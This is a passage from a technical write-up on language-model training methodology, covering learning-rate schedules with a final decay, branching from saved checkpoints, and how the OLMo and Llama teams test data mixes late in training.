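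Neither study tested models above about 1 billion parameters, and choosing between whole datasets is a different task from measuring one behaviour. In the shared runs by Bordt and Pawelczyk, a 179-million-parameter model did poorly on even the simplest maths problems, while models with 546 million parameters or more learned to solve some of them. The effect of contamination also grew with model size. Finding no effect in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a large one would show none. A positive result is more useful, especially if it appears at several sizes and a resumed run of the large model shows it too.

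### Branches that end in a decay

With a cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step after the warm-up depends on the planned length of the run, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run doesn't match any stage of a shorter one. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, studied a simpler schedule. After the warm-up, the learning rate stays constant until a final decay of d steps:

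η(t) = η_max, for t ≤ T − d

η(t) = η_max · (T − t)/d, for t > T − d

Decaying the learning rate linearly over only the last 20% of training did about as well as a cosine schedule. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, average benchmark scores were 46.20 with the linear decay and 46.26 with cosine. In a longer run of a smaller model, a differently shaped decay over just the last 5% of steps nearly matched cosine.

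This makes it possible to get finished models of several lengths from one long run. Suppose a developer trains at a constant rate and saves the full state at step 80,000. A run planned to last 100,000 steps, with a decay over the last 20,000, would have used the same starting weights, batches and learning rate up to that point. Its state would therefore be the same. Starting the decay from the saved checkpoint and continuing with the original batches gives exactly the model that the 100,000-step run would have produced, apart from rounding:

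φ(80,000 → 100,000; original) = φ(0 → 100,000; original)

Hägele and colleagues used this to train models of three lengths at each size for about half the compute of separate runs.

A branch only approximates a run in which a change is made throughout training. If the branch uses different data, it exactly reproduces a run in which the data changed at step 80,000, but a model trained on the changed data from the beginning would have reached that step in a different state. All the differences between late and whole-run insertion described in the previous section therefore apply.

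The branch does avoid testing models before their learning rates have come down, when a difference between two models may still disappear by the end of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, gives an example. Higher learning rates gave a lower training loss at first, and the lowest rate took well over 200 billion tokens to reach a lower loss than the next one up. But after the developers decayed the rate to zero from checkpoints at 300 billion tokens, the final losses were almost the same.

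### How developers use these branches

For a developer choosing data for the last stage of training, the effect of late data is exactly what matters. The OLMo 2 team took a model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and tried seven mixes of text in separate branches of 50 billion tokens. One branch kept the original mix as a control:

| Text in the branch | Multiple-choice average | Maths test |
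|---|---|---|
| No branch (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 28.5 |
| Original mix | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text and reference works | 75.2 | 28.5 |
| The same kinds of text, with more maths | 75.7 | 52.0 |

The last mix raised the multiple-choice average by 6.1 points, but the control, which used the original mix, raised it by 4.4, so the new text accounts for only 1.7 points. The original mix did not improve the maths score, while the added maths text nearly doubled it. Each mix was run only once, so the small multiple-choice differences could be partly noise.

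The same team used shorter branches, which it calls microanneals, to test individual sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later two-stage version. The team first tests one source at a time in branches of 5 to 10 billion tokens, then tests the promising sources together in branches of 100 billion tokens. The second stage can reveal sources that work well alone but add little to the others. The team also tests how well the resulting models respond to post-training.

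Meta's Llama 3 team used a similar method, according to *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025). The team took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens that included the dataset under test. Ostapenko and colleagues argue that a single branch length isn't enough, because the best data source can change with the amount of text.

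They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and branches of 2 to 75 billion tokens. About 10% of each branch came from the source being tested, and a control of the same length had none. Medical text that another model had rewritten worked better than medical web pages selected by a quality filter in the short branches, but worse in the longer ones. The researchers suspect that the rewritten text was too repetitive to remain useful in large amounts. They ran most conditions only once, but the change was a trend across several lengths, which is harder to explain by chance than a single reversed result.

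They solve this by running branches of several lengths and fitting a curve to the results. Researchers could do something similar for resumed runs with little extra compute, by testing the model at several points within the window and comparing it with a control at each point. If two interventions switch order in the ranking between step 100 and step 300, there is little reason to trust either ranking for a run of 143,000 steps.
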